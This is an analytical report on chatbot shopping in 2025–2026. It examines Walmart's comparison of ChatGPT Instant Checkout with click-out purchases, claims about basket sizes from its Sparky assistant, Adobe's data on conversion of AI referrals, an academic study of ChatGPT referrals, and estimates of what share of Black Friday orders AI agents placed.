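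Forrester treats trust as one of several difficulties. It describes completing an order as "actually emotional" and says a shop can easily lose a customer's patience, trust or attention at that point. In its March 2026 survey, regular chatbot users in the United States, Britain and Canada said completing a purchase was what they did least with these tools. This result is consistent with distrust, but Instant Checkout was available only in the United States, so the British and Canadian respondents could not have used it even if they trusted it.

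Retailers and travel companies also cite trust as a reason. Clayton Nelson of Expedia told Modern Retail that customers want to book with a brand they trust to support them if something goes wrong. Expedia has its own interest in direct bookings, though, and a holiday costs more and is harder to undo than a purchase like a bottle of vitamins. Walmart handled returns for its in-chat purchases. Shoppers who didn't realise this may have hesitated, but a clear message beside the "Buy" button would have dealt with that worry.

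Distrust of paying in a chat is different from distrust of a shopping agent, which is software that chooses or orders goods for a person. PPC Land links Walmart's result to an October 2025 argument by Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst, that people like to see their options before deciding. That preference could make people distrust an agent, but Instant Checkout shoppers saw their options and chose for themselves, so it can't explain why in-chat purchases converted worse than click-out purchases.

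Shoppers may be reluctant to pay a retailer through any other company's app, not just through a chatbot. Meta ended in-app checkout on Facebook and Instagram by August 2025 and sent shoppers back to merchants' websites, a retreat that PPC Land compares with OpenAI's. Meta's decision would support this explanation if shoppers had been unwilling to pay in its apps, but PPC Land gives no conversion figures for Meta, and Meta said it wanted to give businesses more control.

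Shoppers may also have hesitated because buying through ChatGPT was new to them, an effect that would fade with time. Danker told the Morgan Stanley audience that new AI technology is sometimes ahead of customers' adoption of it, and Etsy's spokesperson said something similar about ChatGPT.

Shoppers may have been put off by the one-item limit, the avoidable fees, the unused account details and the missing coupons, or they may have been reluctant to pay in a chat at all. OpenAI and Walmart could have fixed those defects, but the fixes would not have removed a general reluctance. Walmart's pilot could not distinguish between these explanations, because everyone who was offered the chatbot's checkout was offered one with the defects.

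### Connecting merchants

OpenAI also had trouble connecting shops. In *OpenAI's Shopping Ambitions Hit Messy Data Reality*, The Information reported that problems with product data had delayed in-chat checkout for most of the merchants OpenAI had promised. Two people with knowledge of the work said that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were still looking for better ways to standardise and share the merchants' product information. Brad Jashinsky, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, had told Modern Retail (2025) in October that organising such data "can take a long time". Payments added to the work because they are complex and have heavy compliance requirements, according to Forrester.

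IDC's *Is there a play for OpenAI in agentic commerce?* (2026) argues that OpenAI's difficulties were more fundamental than slow integration. In IDC's view, OpenAI would need years to become a true commerce platform because it would have to build up merchant relationships, transaction histories, order fulfillment systems and millions of product listings.

These difficulties help explain why OpenAI gave up on Instant Checkout, but they reveal little about Walmart's conversion rate, because Walmart had already connected. They may have affected it indirectly. So few merchants took part that most ChatGPT users would rarely have seen a "Buy" button and had little chance to get used to one.

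### Who benefits from each explanation?

Danker's remedies all bring the purchase back into the customer's Walmart account, which lets Walmart combine baskets, recognise members and learn about its customers. In Walmart's transcript, Danker says that Sparky would use people's past purchases, in stores and online, to choose products to show them. That would also help Walmart's advertising business, which brought in $6.4 billion worldwide in the company's 2026 financial year, 46% more than the year before, according to PPC Land.

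Etsy's spokesperson said Instant Checkout mostly let retailers see a transaction once the purchase was complete, whereas an app could give them shopper data earlier, as Mishra reports from CNBC's coverage. Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the market research firm Circana, asked Modern Retail why a retailer would want to "give someone else control" of its customer base and be left merely restocking people's cupboards.

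Walmart's commercial interest is a reason not to treat Danker's explanation as neutral, especially since he has published none of the customer research or order data that might support it. His explanation could still be true. A customer can prefer Walmart's checkout because it saves her $6.99, even if Walmart prefers it for the data and advertising.

His complaints also support the case for a better checkout, though not necessarily Walmart's own. On 19 March 2026, Google added a shopping cart for AI agents and a way to link loyalty accounts to its Universal Commerce Protocol, a rival to the Agentic Commerce Protocol, according to a later Forrester review. Five days later, the clothing retailer Gap announced that it would sell directly inside Gemini using Google's system. Gap's technology chief told CNBC that Google's system gave merchants more control than OpenAI's, although Gap was still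 testing the arrangement. Gap presumably values its customers' data too, but it was willing to try in-chat purchases on better terms.

Walmart has continued to set its own terms for outside assistants. In *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, published on 21 October 2026, Walmart introduced a Walmart Agent Gateway and new conditions for AI agents that shop for its customers.

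OpenAI's stated reason for the change, a lack of flexibility, concerns merchants more than shoppers. In its March post, OpenAI said it wanted to give merchants "options for how they convert consumers". Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pulls back from in-chat shopping as ecommerce reality bites* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on meeting "merchants and users where they are". OpenAI did not concede in either statement that people were unwilling to buy. It still needed merchants to supply their product listings, so it had good reason to present the retreat as a concession to them.

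Retail Gazette also writes that OpenAI's "internal data" showed many people researching products but relatively few completing purchases. That sounds firmer than the claim from a single anonymous source in The Information. Even if it is correct, it doesn't explain why relatively few people completed purchases.

Forrester has less at stake in who runs the checkout, though it sells advice to merchants and told them to keep their own checkout, along with "its related data and margin protection". It calls buying directly in chatbots "unproven" and thinks OpenAI ended Instant Checkout early. That is a fair reading of the evidence, because OpenAI had not yet delivered the multi-item baskets that would have tested Danker's explanation.

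## Did Walmart sell more once shoppers used its own checkout?

Sparky gave ChatGPT users the shared baskets, log-ins and membership benefits that Instant Checkout had lacked. If Danker was right about why in-chat purchases did badly, Sparky should have converted much better. But Walmart does not appear to have published a conversion rate for Sparky inside ChatGPT. Its executives have talked about how many people use Sparky and how much they spend per order, without separating ChatGPT from Walmart's own app and website.

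### How Sparky works inside ChatGPT

A purchase still begins with a question to ChatGPT, which determines whether a Walmart product appears in its answer. When the shopper taps the product, Sparky now opens in a window inside ChatGPT and handles the rest of the purchase, Danker said in March, according to Walmart's transcript.

The shopper is then logged in to her Walmart account, and her basket is the same one she uses in Walmart's app and on its website, so she can add protein powder she finds in ChatGPT to her weekly grocery order. Sparky can check whether she is a member, which affects her fees, and can suggest items to go with the powder. She pays through Walmart's own system, The Paypers reports. She can also close ChatGPT and finish the order in Walmart's app the next day.

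Walmart runs the Sparky app in ChatGPT, which combines features of the two routes compared in the pilot. Shoppers stay in the ChatGPT window, as with an in-chat purchase, but use Walmart's checkout, as with a click-out purchase. Good sales through Sparky would show that people are willing to buy without leaving a chatbot, but would provide little evidence about whether they trust the chatbot company to handle the payment.

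Danker expected Sparky to improve on both links and Instant Checkout. He told the Morgan Stanley audience that a link takes shoppers to a completely different site, where they first see a question about cookies. By that reasoning, Sparky should convert at least as well as click-out purchases, which converted about three times as well as Instant Checkout.

New customers may find the new route harder. ChatGPT had been bringing them to Walmart, and they are the least likely to have an account. Instant Checkout let them buy without one. If they have to create an account before buying through Sparky, some will probably give up, even though logging in helps regular customers.

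When the ChatGPT app launched, EMARKETER judged that Walmart's assistant, Sparky, was "not yet fully reliable" and that this could make it harder for Walmart to keep the customers it was gaining.

### Who could use it

Walmart opened the ChatGPT version to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March 2026. The trade publication Payments Dive described it at launch as covering everything from finding a product to paying for it. According to The Paypers, Walmart expected to bring Sparky to Gemini in April and to add free ChatGPT users later that spring. It was also talking to Anthropic about putting Sparky in its chatbot, Claude.

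Only the launch for paying subscribers is certain. Walmart wrote in a post about its AI agents that it had "announced integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini", but this does not show that shoppers could already use Sparky in Gemini.

The Gemini version was also going to leave out fresh food, frozen food and anything from outside sellers at first, according to Fortune's report on Walmart's January announcement. Those exclusions would matter for a test of the shared basket, because fresh food is a large part of what regular customers keep in their baskets. Leaving out outside sellers would also remove most of the nearly half a billion items Walmart offers online.

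### What a conversion rate for Sparky would have to measure

If Walmart did publish a conversion rate for Sparky in ChatGPT, comparing it with the pilot's would require care. Sparky's first users there were all paying subscribers, while Instant Checkout had also been open to free users. Subscribers may have more money to spend and be more used to relying on ChatGPT, so a higher rate in the spring of 2026 could be due to the difference in users rather than the checkout.

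The pilot's problems with denominators and delayed purchases would also return. Sparky opens only after a shopper taps a product, so Walmart would most likely calculate conversion per opening, which would look much better than an Instant Checkout rate per view. Shoppers are now logged in, so Walmart can also credit ChatGPT with purchases they finish in the Walmart app the next day. It could not easily have done this during the pilot, so Sparky's recorded sales could rise even if shoppers bought no more than before.

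Randomly assigning shoppers to Sparky or a plain link to Walmart's website would avoid most of these problems, and would be easier now that Walmart can follow logged-in customers on both routes.

### Larger orders

John Furner, McMillon's successor as chief executive, gave investors the first of Walmart's figures on 19 February 2026. He said in Walmart's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers who used Sparky had an average order value about 35% higher than those who didn't. The figure covers the quarter from November to January, before Sparky opened in ChatGPT, so it describes Sparky in Walmart's own app and website and cannot be a result of replacing Instant Checkout.

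Furner was comparing two groups of customers, but his colleagues soon described the gap between them as an effect of Sparky. On the same call, David Guggina, who runs Walmart's American business, said of customers that using Sparky "drives them to build bigger baskets". The next day, in Walmart's *Q4 FY26 Buyside Investor Call* (2026), the finance chief, John David Rainey, described the gap as a change over time, "a 35% increase in overall spend", though he added that Walmart was "really early on here".

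"Overall spend" is also a broader claim than Furner's. A customer who replaces two $50 orders with one $100 order doubles her average order value without spending more. Guggina mentioned "greater frequency" as a benefit of Sparky, which would rule this out, but he gave no number.

By the autumn, people usually described AI as the cause of larger baskets. Business Standard's *AI has improved basket size by 35%, says Walmart CTO Suresh Kumar* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that Kumar, Walmart's global technology chief, credited AI with the 35% improvement.

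On 19 November Furner raised the figure, telling analysts that customers using Sparky found more of what they wanted and had baskets 40% larger, according to 格隆汇, a Chinese financial news service, in its report of the call, *沃尔玛：AI购物智能体正推动购物篮规模扩大* (2026). The report gives no baseline for the 40%. Furner was probably comparing users with non-users again, but he could have meant the same customers' earlier baskets. The next day Best (2026) wrote in *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals* that Sparky "has led to" the increase.

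### More users

Walmart's user figures are less open to dispute. In February, Guggina said that about half of Walmart's app users had used Sparky. On the May earnings call, Walmart said that weekly users had more than doubled in one quarter, as Canadian Grocer reported. In November, Furner said that American use from August to October had more than doubled from a year earlier. Walmart had also just launched Sparky in Mexico, Canada and at Sam's Club in the United States.

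The last two growth figures are hard to reconcile. If weekly users doubled between the winter and the spring, a doubling over the whole year would leave almost no growth for the other three quarters. "More than doubled" could mean a much larger rise, and Furner may have been counting something other than weekly users. The two figures therefore don't establish a steady rate of growth.

EarningsBeat, an unofficial summary of the May call, quotes Walmart's management as saying that units bought through Sparky had "grown more than 4x the previous quarter". Since weekly users doubled, the average user would have bought about twice as many items through Sparky.

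This is the closest Walmart has come to saying that it sold more through Sparky, and the quarter included the first weeks of the ChatGPT app. But an item bought through Sparky is not necessarily an extra sale. Danker gave the example of Sparky offering to add a household's regular weekly purchases to its basket. If the household accepts, 30 items it used to find with the search box count as 30 units bought through Sparky, but Walmart's total sales don't change. By May, Sparky could also reorder repeat purchases automatically, according to Canadian Grocer, so some of the fourfold rise may have come from customers using Sparky to buy groceries they already bought elsewhere in the app.

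### Why larger baskets do not show that Sparky causes more buying

Average order value leaves out everyone who didn't buy, so Sparky could have larger orders and still sell less. Suppose 1,000 shopping trips with Sparky produce 30 orders averaging $81, for $2,430 in sales, and 1,000 trips with the search box produce 50 orders averaging $60, for $3,000. These numbers are invented, except for the 35% difference in order size, which matches Furner's comparison.

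Even the 35% may come mostly from who uses Sparky and what they want, a selection effect like those in the ChatGPT pilot. A shopper planning a birthday party for twelve children has more reason to ask an assistant for help than one who just needs batteries and can search for them. The party planner would also spend more without the assistant.

A moderate difference in how often the two groups place big orders is enough to produce a 35% gap in average spending. Suppose a big shop costs $140 and a quick one $40, whether or not the shopper uses Sparky. If 41% of Sparky users' orders are big shops, their average order is $81. If the share is only 20% for everyone else, their average is $60. Sparky users then spend 35% more per order, even though Sparky has not persuaded anyone to buy anything.

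What people buy through Sparky makes this more likely. Danker named tyres among its top items, because a shopper who can't remember the size can tell Sparky what car she drives. A set of four tyres costs far more than a week's bananas and bread. Phone chargers, his other example, lower the average, but it would take many of them to offset one set of tyres.

Walmart's newer features also suit people with long lists. *Walmart's AI agent Sparky turns photos of handwritten lists into carts* (Rijo, 2026) describes how, since 30 October 2026, Sparky has been able to turn a photograph of a handwritten shopping list into a basket. Walmart's example is a holiday list of nine items costing $64.21. Sparky can also write a recipe and add its ingredients to a basket, according to *Walmart ramps up Sparky features in time for the holidays* (Silberstein, 2026). These features came too late to explain Furner's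 40%, because the quarter he was describing ended the day after Walmart introduced them, but they could well widen the gap in later quarters.

Another problem with the February figure is that Furner compared customers who use Sparky with customers who don't, rather than orders placed through Sparky with other orders. About half of app users had tried Sparky by then, but two weeks later Danker said that the search box still "drives the vast majority of items" added to baskets. So many of the orders behind the 35% may have had little to do with Sparky. If a customer asked Sparky about a phone charger in November and used the search box for her Christmas food shopping in December, Walmart might have counted both orders in the Sparky group.

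Still, Sparky does things that should make people buy more. It suggests items that go with the one the shopper came for and reminds a household that is about to run out of detergent. Peter Keith, the analyst who hosted the February call with Rainey, recalled Walmart's head of investor relations telling him that Sparky "went to boot camp for building baskets". Sparky probably causes some of the gap. But adding even 5% or 10% to people's orders would be a success for a retailer of Walmart's size, and Walmart hasn't published anything that shows whether the effect is that small or the full 35%.

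If early Sparky users were simply Walmart's biggest spenders, we might expect the gap in basket size to have narrowed as more ordinary customers joined them. PYMNTS's *The Era of Guessing What’s on the Shelf Is Over* (2026) reported in June that Sparky users still had larger baskets, and by November the gap had apparently grown.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because customers who start using Sparky also leave the group of non-users, which can widen the gap even if nobody changes what they spend. Suppose three equally large groups of customers have orders that always average $153, $127 and $100. If only the biggest spenders use Sparky, their average is 35% higher than the $113.50 average of the other two groups. Once the middle group starts using it too, users average $140, which is 40% more than the $100 average of the remaining non-users.

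The same caution applies to Amazon's sales claims for its shopping assistant, Rufus. A shopper who asks Rufus which of two coffee makers is quieter has already narrowed the choice to two, and is more likely to buy one than someone who is just scrolling.

Walmart could answer this question in its own app without outside help. It would hide Sparky from a random group of customers for a month or two, then compare all their purchases with those of other customers, including orders that didn't involve Sparky. Retailers routinely test features this way, so Walmart may well have the answer already.

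### Shoppers who arrive already decided

Walmart's latest finding is that shoppers who reach it through AI shopping agents are more inclined to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Sees Higher Conversion Rates From AI Shoppers* (2026), published on 8 December. "Shopping agents" probably refers loosely to chatbots and similar assistants. If so, these visits are AI referrals, made by people who followed a link or recommendation to Walmart. The comparison is presumably with Walmart's other online visitors.

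This finding is consistent with the pilot's one-third figure. People who arrived from a chatbot had the higher conversion rate in Walmart's March comparison, and they were still buying readily in December. Neither finding shows that people had become more willing to pay inside a chatbot.

PYMNTS also suggests that this is because many of these shoppers have made up their minds by the time they get to Walmart. If so, their higher conversion rate is largely a selection effect. The chatbot has already compared products for them, and the people who were only curious never left the chat. Walmart may still win sales that would otherwise have gone to a competitor, but sending an undecided shopper through a chatbot would not necessarily make her more likely to buy.

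### Orders from other companies' agents

By autumn 2026, Walmart was also preparing for purchases in which the customer might never see Sparky. On 21 October it introduced the Walmart Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and new terms for AI agents. It said these would help customers shop through AI assistants with more "transparency, security, control and convenience".

The new tools let AI agents complete transactions as well as shop, according to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) reports that they cover Walmart's websites and its marketplace of outside sellers. This could open far more of Walmart's range to outside software than the 200,000 products in the ChatGPT pilot.

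Walmart has built a gateway for sales outside its own website and app, so it probably does not object to such sales in principle. The gateway goes further than Instant Checkout did in one respect, because an agent might choose the product and place the order without the customer. Walmart would then have little chance to suggest an HDMI cable to go with the television.

Walmart seems to have objected to the terms on which Instant Checkout made those sales. Its post about AI agents describes a future in which "retailers maintain control of their experiences", and Axios had already listed Walmart in March among the retailers keeping more control. The gateway lets Walmart set the rules that outside agents have to follow. Danker had told investors that a shopping agent need not end Walmart's advertising business, because somebody still has to decide which products the agent sees first.

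The gateway is evidence of what Walmart will accept, but its customers may want something else. In March, Danker expected people to hand over chores such as restocking the fridge but thought they enjoyed choosing clothes and home goods too much to give that up. Asked how much of the rest they would want to automate completely, he said, "I don't know," but guessed it would be much less than the headlines implied.

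## Do shoppers sent from a chatbot buy on retailers' own sites?

In September 2026, AI referrals to US retail sites converted 90% better than other visits and brought in 83% more revenue per visit. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) took these figures from Adobe, which tracks visits and sales on many large retailers' websites. Walmart said in December that shoppers who came to it through AI were also more inclined to buy. But until August 2025, AI referrals converted worse than other traffic in Adobe's data, and an academic study of 973 websites found the same for that period.

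### How retailers count AI referrals

Retailers' analytics software can usually trace where a click came from. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) uses these clicks to measure AI traffic and compares it with visits from channels such as social media, email and paid search. The AI sources include chat services and AI-powered browsers (Retail Brew, 2025). Some clicks in those browsers may come from shopping agents rather than people, but agents can hardly be driving the results. They placed only about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, according to Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026).

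Adobe's conversion rate is the share of visits that end in a purchase, so it depends on which visit the software credits with the purchase. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT for a quiet kettle, then types Walmart's address into his browser that evening and buys one. The software records a direct visit, so the sale doesn't raise ChatGPT's conversion rate. If he instead clicks ChatGPT's link at lunchtime and returns on his own in the evening to buy the kettle, the software records an AI referral without a purchase and a direct visit with one. This lowers ChatGPT's conversion rate, although ChatGPT helped to sell the kettle in both cases.

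Such visits may be common. In a July 2026 survey for Adobe's *AI Traffic Trends Report* (2026), 66% of consumers said they went directly to a brand's website to check an AI recommendation. Their answers don't show how often they do this or buy afterward, so the 66% figure can't be used to correct the conversion rate.

Referral counts can also overstate how many sales a chatbot's links produce. A regular Walmart customer who has already chosen a kettle may ask ChatGPT only for the product page, and analytics software will still count her order as a sale from an AI referral.

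### Adobe's figures for 2026

Adobe bases its analysis on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. AI referrals are a small share of these, but even 0.1% would be a billion visits, so a 90% difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adobe publishes the relative difference between the two conversion rates but not the rates themselves. It declined to give them to the trade magazine Chief Marketer, whose article *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds* illustrated July's 60% advantage with hypothetical rates of 8% and 5%. Rates of 0.8% and 0.5% would also give a 60% advantage.

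Revenue per visit is the conversion rate multiplied by the average order value. In the September figures, AI referrals converted 90% better than other visitors but brought in only 83% more revenue per visit, so their orders were about 4% smaller. On Cyber Monday, the Monday after Thanksgiving, Adobe found that AI referrals converted 72% better and brought in 103% more revenue per visit, so their orders must have been about 18% larger, perhaps because people had asked chatbots about electronics and other expensive goods on sale.

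*AI Shopping Traffic Converts 74% Better Than Traditional Browsing* (Scott, 2026) gives a conversion advantage of 74% for Thanksgiving and attributes it to Adobe Analytics. This second-hand figure is probably right, because it is close to Adobe's own figure for four days later, and Scott's total for online spending on Thanksgiving, $7.1 billion, matches the one in Adobe's Cyber Monday release.

Both holiday figures are below September's 90%, but this doesn't mean the advantage was shrinking. Many people who visit a shop on a sale day have come to buy, however they got there, so other channels convert better too. A comparison with the same days a year earlier is more useful. The advantage was 54% on Thanksgiving 2025, according to Adobe's *Quarterly AI Traffic Report* (2026), and 17% on Cyber Monday 2025, so it grew on both days.

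### How the gap reversed

Adobe's own reports and press coverage of them give the following history for US retail sites.

| Period | Conversion rate of AI referrals compared with other visits |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | 43% lower |
| January 2025 | 49% lower |
| April 2025 | 38% lower |
| July 2025 | 23% lower |
| August 2025 | 9% lower |
| November and December 2025 | 31% higher |
| May 2026 | 54% higher |
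| July 2026 | 60% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |

Chief Marketer reports that July 2026 was the eleventh month in a row in which AI referrals converted better, so the streak probably began in September 2025.

The direction is clear, but Adobe's early numbers are not all consistent. *Traffic to U.S. retail websites from Generative AI sources jumps 1,200 percent* (2025), which Adobe published in March, reported that AI visits were 9% less likely to convert. eCommerceNews later reported much larger gaps from Adobe's data, 49% in January and 38% in April. Adobe may have changed its method in between.

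The revenue figures conflict as well. In August 2025, Adobe said an AI visit in July had been worth 27% less than other visits. A year later, Adobe said other visits had been worth 128% more at that time, which would make an AI visit worth 56% less. An earlier report from Adobe (2026), with conversion data for May, contains the same 128% figure, so Adobe may have carried it over without updating it.

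Adobe's starting figures, for July 2024, are even less reliable. Adobe reported that AI visitors' conversion rate was 43% lower and their revenue per visit 97% lower. Both could be true only if their orders were about a twentieth of the normal size. So few people came from chatbots that month that the percentages probably mean little.

### A study that found the opposite

Maximilian Kaiser of the University of Hamburg and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management reached a much less favourable result in *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2026). They analysed Google Analytics records from 973 websites around the world, with combined yearly revenue of about $20 billion. The records run from August 2024, when ChatGPT began linking to shops, to the end of July 2025. Kaiser and Schulze compared about 50,000 purchases by visitors from ChatGPT with 164 million by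 visitors from other channels.

The study credited each purchase to the link or channel that brought the shopper to the site, an approach known as last-click attribution. It then compared the channels using a statistical model that held the website, device type and month constant. Without these controls, ChatGPT could appear to have a low conversion rate only because it sent more people to sites where few visitors buy.

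Visitors from paid social media posts were 53% less likely to buy than visitors from ChatGPT, but visitors from every other channel were more likely to buy. Those who arrived from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than ChatGPT visitors, and those who came through affiliate links, for which a shop pays a commission, were 86% more likely. The difference for unpaid search lost statistical significance in several checks, including one limited to the last three months. The gaps for affiliate links and paid search were much larger.

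#### Date

Timing explains most of the apparent conflict with Adobe. University of Hamburg Business School's *ChatGPT redirects to e-commerce websites* (2025) publicised the study in November 2025, when AI referrals were already ahead in Adobe's data, but the study's data end a month before AI referrals took that lead.

The two sources agree surprisingly well for the months they both cover. Kaiser and Schulze publish total visits and purchases for the last three, six and twelve months of their data. Subtracting the totals for the shorter periods from those for the longer ones gives unadjusted conversion rates for three successive periods.

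| Period | ChatGPT visits | All visits | Gap | Adobe's nearest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to January 2025 | 0.76% | 1.60% | 53% lower | 49% lower (January) |
| February to late April 2025 | 0.89% | 1.51% | 41% lower | 38% lower (April) |
| Late April to July 2025 | 1.14% | 1.57% | 27% lower | 23% lower (July) |

The calculation is approximate, partly because the last period covers 953 sites instead of 973. But the gap is nearly the same size in two unrelated sets of websites and closes at nearly the same speed. This supports Adobe's later series for 2025 and makes the 9% in its March report look like the outlier.

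Kaiser and Schulze's study doesn't confirm Adobe's figures for 2026. They projected their trend a year ahead with four models, and in three of them ChatGPT gained on unpaid search but didn't catch up. Adobe's AI referrals overtook the average of all other channels almost immediately. The difference may be due to changes in the chatbots, which Kaiser and Schulze had warned could upset their projections, or large American retailers may have done better than the study's more varied sites.

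#### Site mix

According to Adobe's *Cyber Monday Hits Record $14.25 Billion in Online Spending* (2025), most of the 100 largest online retailers in the United States use Adobe Analytics. The sites Kaiser and Schulze studied come from every continent and include sites for finance, vehicles and job listings as well as ordinary shops.

Conversion rates depend on what a site sells. On sites in categories the authors classed as complex, such as vehicles and business services, visitors from ChatGPT converted better than those from unpaid search, email and direct visits. In March 2025, Adobe found that AI referrals converted best in electronics and jewellery, and worst in clothing, home goods and groceries. But the mix of sites can't explain much of the overall disagreement between the two sources, because their gaps were similar when they covered the same months.

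Marketing and software companies have reported that visitors from AI chatbots buy more often than visitors from other sources. Kaiser and Schulze cite ThoughtMetric's study of 100 websites, where 6.7% of visitors from ChatGPT bought something, compared with 3.9% from unpaid search. They also cite Seer Interactive's case study of a single site, where the rates were 15.9% and 1.8%. Around Thanksgiving 2025, Salesforce reported that AI traffic worldwide converted 600% better than other traffic, while Adobe reported 54% for the United States, according to Digital Commerce 360. Results can evidently differ widely depending on which sites a company includes and what it counts as AI traffic.

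#### Method

Adobe compares AI referrals with all other traffic combined, while Kaiser and Schulze compare ChatGPT with each channel separately. A channel can have a higher conversion rate than the average but a lower one than affiliate links and paid search, especially if paid social posts lower that average.

The study also adjusts for the device people use. The method note in Adobe's August 2026 report mentions no such adjustment, which could change the results a lot. RTTNews reported in November 2025 that about 70% of retail visits, but only 52% of online revenue, came from mobile devices. A desktop visit therefore brought in about twice as much revenue as a mobile one. Adobe reported that 74% of AI referrals in July 2025 came from desktops.

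With that mix of devices, the average AI referral would have been worth about 37% more than the average visit even if the chatbot had no effect on what people bought. AI referrals were worth 32% more in the 2025 holiday season, so the device mix could explain the entire advantage then. It can't explain all of the 83% advantage in September 2026, and it probably explains a smaller share of it, because AI referrals were already shifting towards phones in 2025.

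Another part of the advantage arises because AI visitors are less likely to leave at once. Adobe found that about 27% of other visits in July 2026 ended without a second click, and that AI visitors were 34% less likely to leave that way. Excluding these visits from both groups reduces the conversion advantage that month from 60% to about 42%. Chatbots may be better at sending people to the right page, which is useful to a retailer, but the remaining visitors differ less than the 60% figure suggests.

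AI users may also have more money. Adobe found that places with higher incomes had more AI traffic, with a correlation of 0.8. Shoppers in those places might be more likely to buy no matter how they reached the site.

Adobe has a commercial interest in these results because it sells analytics and AI products to retailers. Along with the September figures, it published a score for how easily AI systems can read a retailer's pages, and the average US retail homepage got 63%. A retailer that believes AI visitors are worth nearly twice as much as others has good reason to pay for help raising that score. Adobe did publish the poor results of 2024 and early 2025, though, and Kaiser and Schulze's totals support most of those. Kaiser works for Grips Intelligence, the market research company that supplied the data for their study, but Kaiser and Schulze say the company had no role in its design or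 conclusions.

### A high conversion rate on few visits

Suppose an online shop gets 100,000 visits, of which 1,000 are AI referrals. If 3.8% of the AI referrals and 2% of the other visits end in a purchase, the AI referrals' conversion rate is 90% higher. The AI referrals produce 38 orders, compared with 1,980 from the other visits.

ChatGPT was a small channel in 2025 for the sites Kaiser and Schulze studied. From February to July, it accounted for 4.1 million of their 6 billion visits and $6.1 million of their $11.5 billion in revenue. Even if its visitors had converted at a rate 90% above the average, they would have placed only about 122,000 orders, or roughly one in every 760 orders on the sites.

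The channel has grown since then. AI referrals made up less than 3% of visits to US retail sites in the 2025 holiday season, according to a chart in Adobe's January 2026 report. On Cyber Monday 2026, AI traffic was 91% higher than a year earlier. If the share had been as high as 3% and had grown at that rate, AI referrals would have made up just under 6% of visits and, with twice the revenue per visit, about 11% of online revenue. This is a rough upper limit, and the true share could be far lower. Paid search brought in 31.5% of online revenue that day, and affiliates and partners 25.1%, according to Adobe.

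The conversion rate of visitors from ChatGPT hasn't so far fallen as their numbers have grown, as often happens with a small channel because its first users tend to be unusually keen. Kaiser and Schulze suggest that people are getting better at using chatbots, since visitors from ChatGPT converted relatively well on sites with younger or more technically minded audiences. But these visitors' orders were getting smaller, which offset part of the gain in revenue.

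### Why this makes in-chat checkout harder to justify

The click-out purchases in Walmart's comparison came from shoppers referred by AI, who Adobe says "tend to know what they want before they get there". An in-chat checkout could therefore convert as well as a retailer's ordinary website and still look like a failure. If ordinary visits convert at 2% and AI referrals at 3.8%, as in the example above, an in-chat checkout that converts at 2% does 47% worse than the link it replaces. That comparison matters to a retailer that can show either a "Buy" button or a link, although Adobe's rates leave out people who saw a link and ignored it.

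If Walmart's customers behaved like those in Adobe's data, shoppers in the chat bought less often than ordinary visitors to its site. Adobe found that AI referrals converted 31% better than other visits in the 2025 holiday season, during the pilot. If ordinary visits to Walmart's site converted at 2%, its click-out rate would have been about 2.6% and its in-chat rate about 0.9%, less than half the ordinary rate. Walmart's actual numbers could be quite different, and its in-chat rate may have been calculated with a different denominator.

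Many visitors sent by AI also seem to want more from a retailer's site than a way to pay. Adobe reported that on Cyber Monday 2026 they viewed 47% more pages per visit than other visitors, stayed 94% longer and were 67% more likely to put something in their baskets. A shopper who knows which product she wants may still check the delivery date and read the reviews. Buying through Instant Checkout meant skipping most of this. However, Kaiser and Schulze found that visitors from ChatGPT viewed fewer pages than those from any other channel except paid social.

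An in-chat checkout could still add sales if it reached people who wouldn't click a link, such as someone who wants a stain remover but won't open another site to buy it. Adobe's data can't show how many of these people there are, because they never reach a retailer's site.

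## How many people buy inside a chatbot when they can?

Manic reports that shopping agents placed about one in 6,150 orders (0.016%) on Black Friday 2026, although more than half of that day's shoppers used AI to help them choose. This figure is a share of all orders, not a conversion rate, because it leaves out the people who could have bought through an agent and didn't. For example, if agents placed 1,000 orders, the conversion rate would be 50% if 2,000 people had asked an agent about a product, but 1% if 100,000 had.

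### How many orders did agents place?

The share depends on which shops are counted and what qualifies as an agent's order, and Manic's headline and summary specify neither. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, counts an order only if the agent completed it for the shopper, from finding the product to paying for it, so it excludes AI referrals.

AI seems to sell much more if purchases completed outside the chatbot also count. Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026) reported that Shopify's merchants received 6.6 times as many orders through AI over the Black Friday weekend as a year earlier. Shopify's merchants generally take payment on their own online stores, so most of these were presumably click-out purchases. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) gave a growth figure half as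 large, also from Shopify, and pointed out that nobody had put a dollar figure on the channel.

*Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Nichols, 2026) credits AI with part of the increase, but this claim is hard to judge without that starting figure. If AI brought in 0.5% of Shopify's orders in 2025, growing to 6.6 times that level would add 2.8 percentage points to total orders. If it brought in 0.05%, the same growth would add less than 0.3 points.

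Estimates of agents' own share of purchases differ even more. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the head of Accenture Song, the marketing arm of the consulting firm Accenture, who puts it at less than 1% of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. *美国黑五消费* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gives 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value. The order share is about 25 times Manic's figure.

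Huxiu's summary attributes the 0.4% to Forter, but this doesn't fit Forter's other numbers. Forter found that orders placed by agents averaged $218 this season, against $98 for direct purchases. At those averages, 0.4% of orders would make up about 0.9% of the value, not the 0.2% Huxiu reports. The article's main text introduces the two percentages only as "another set of data", so they may come from another source.

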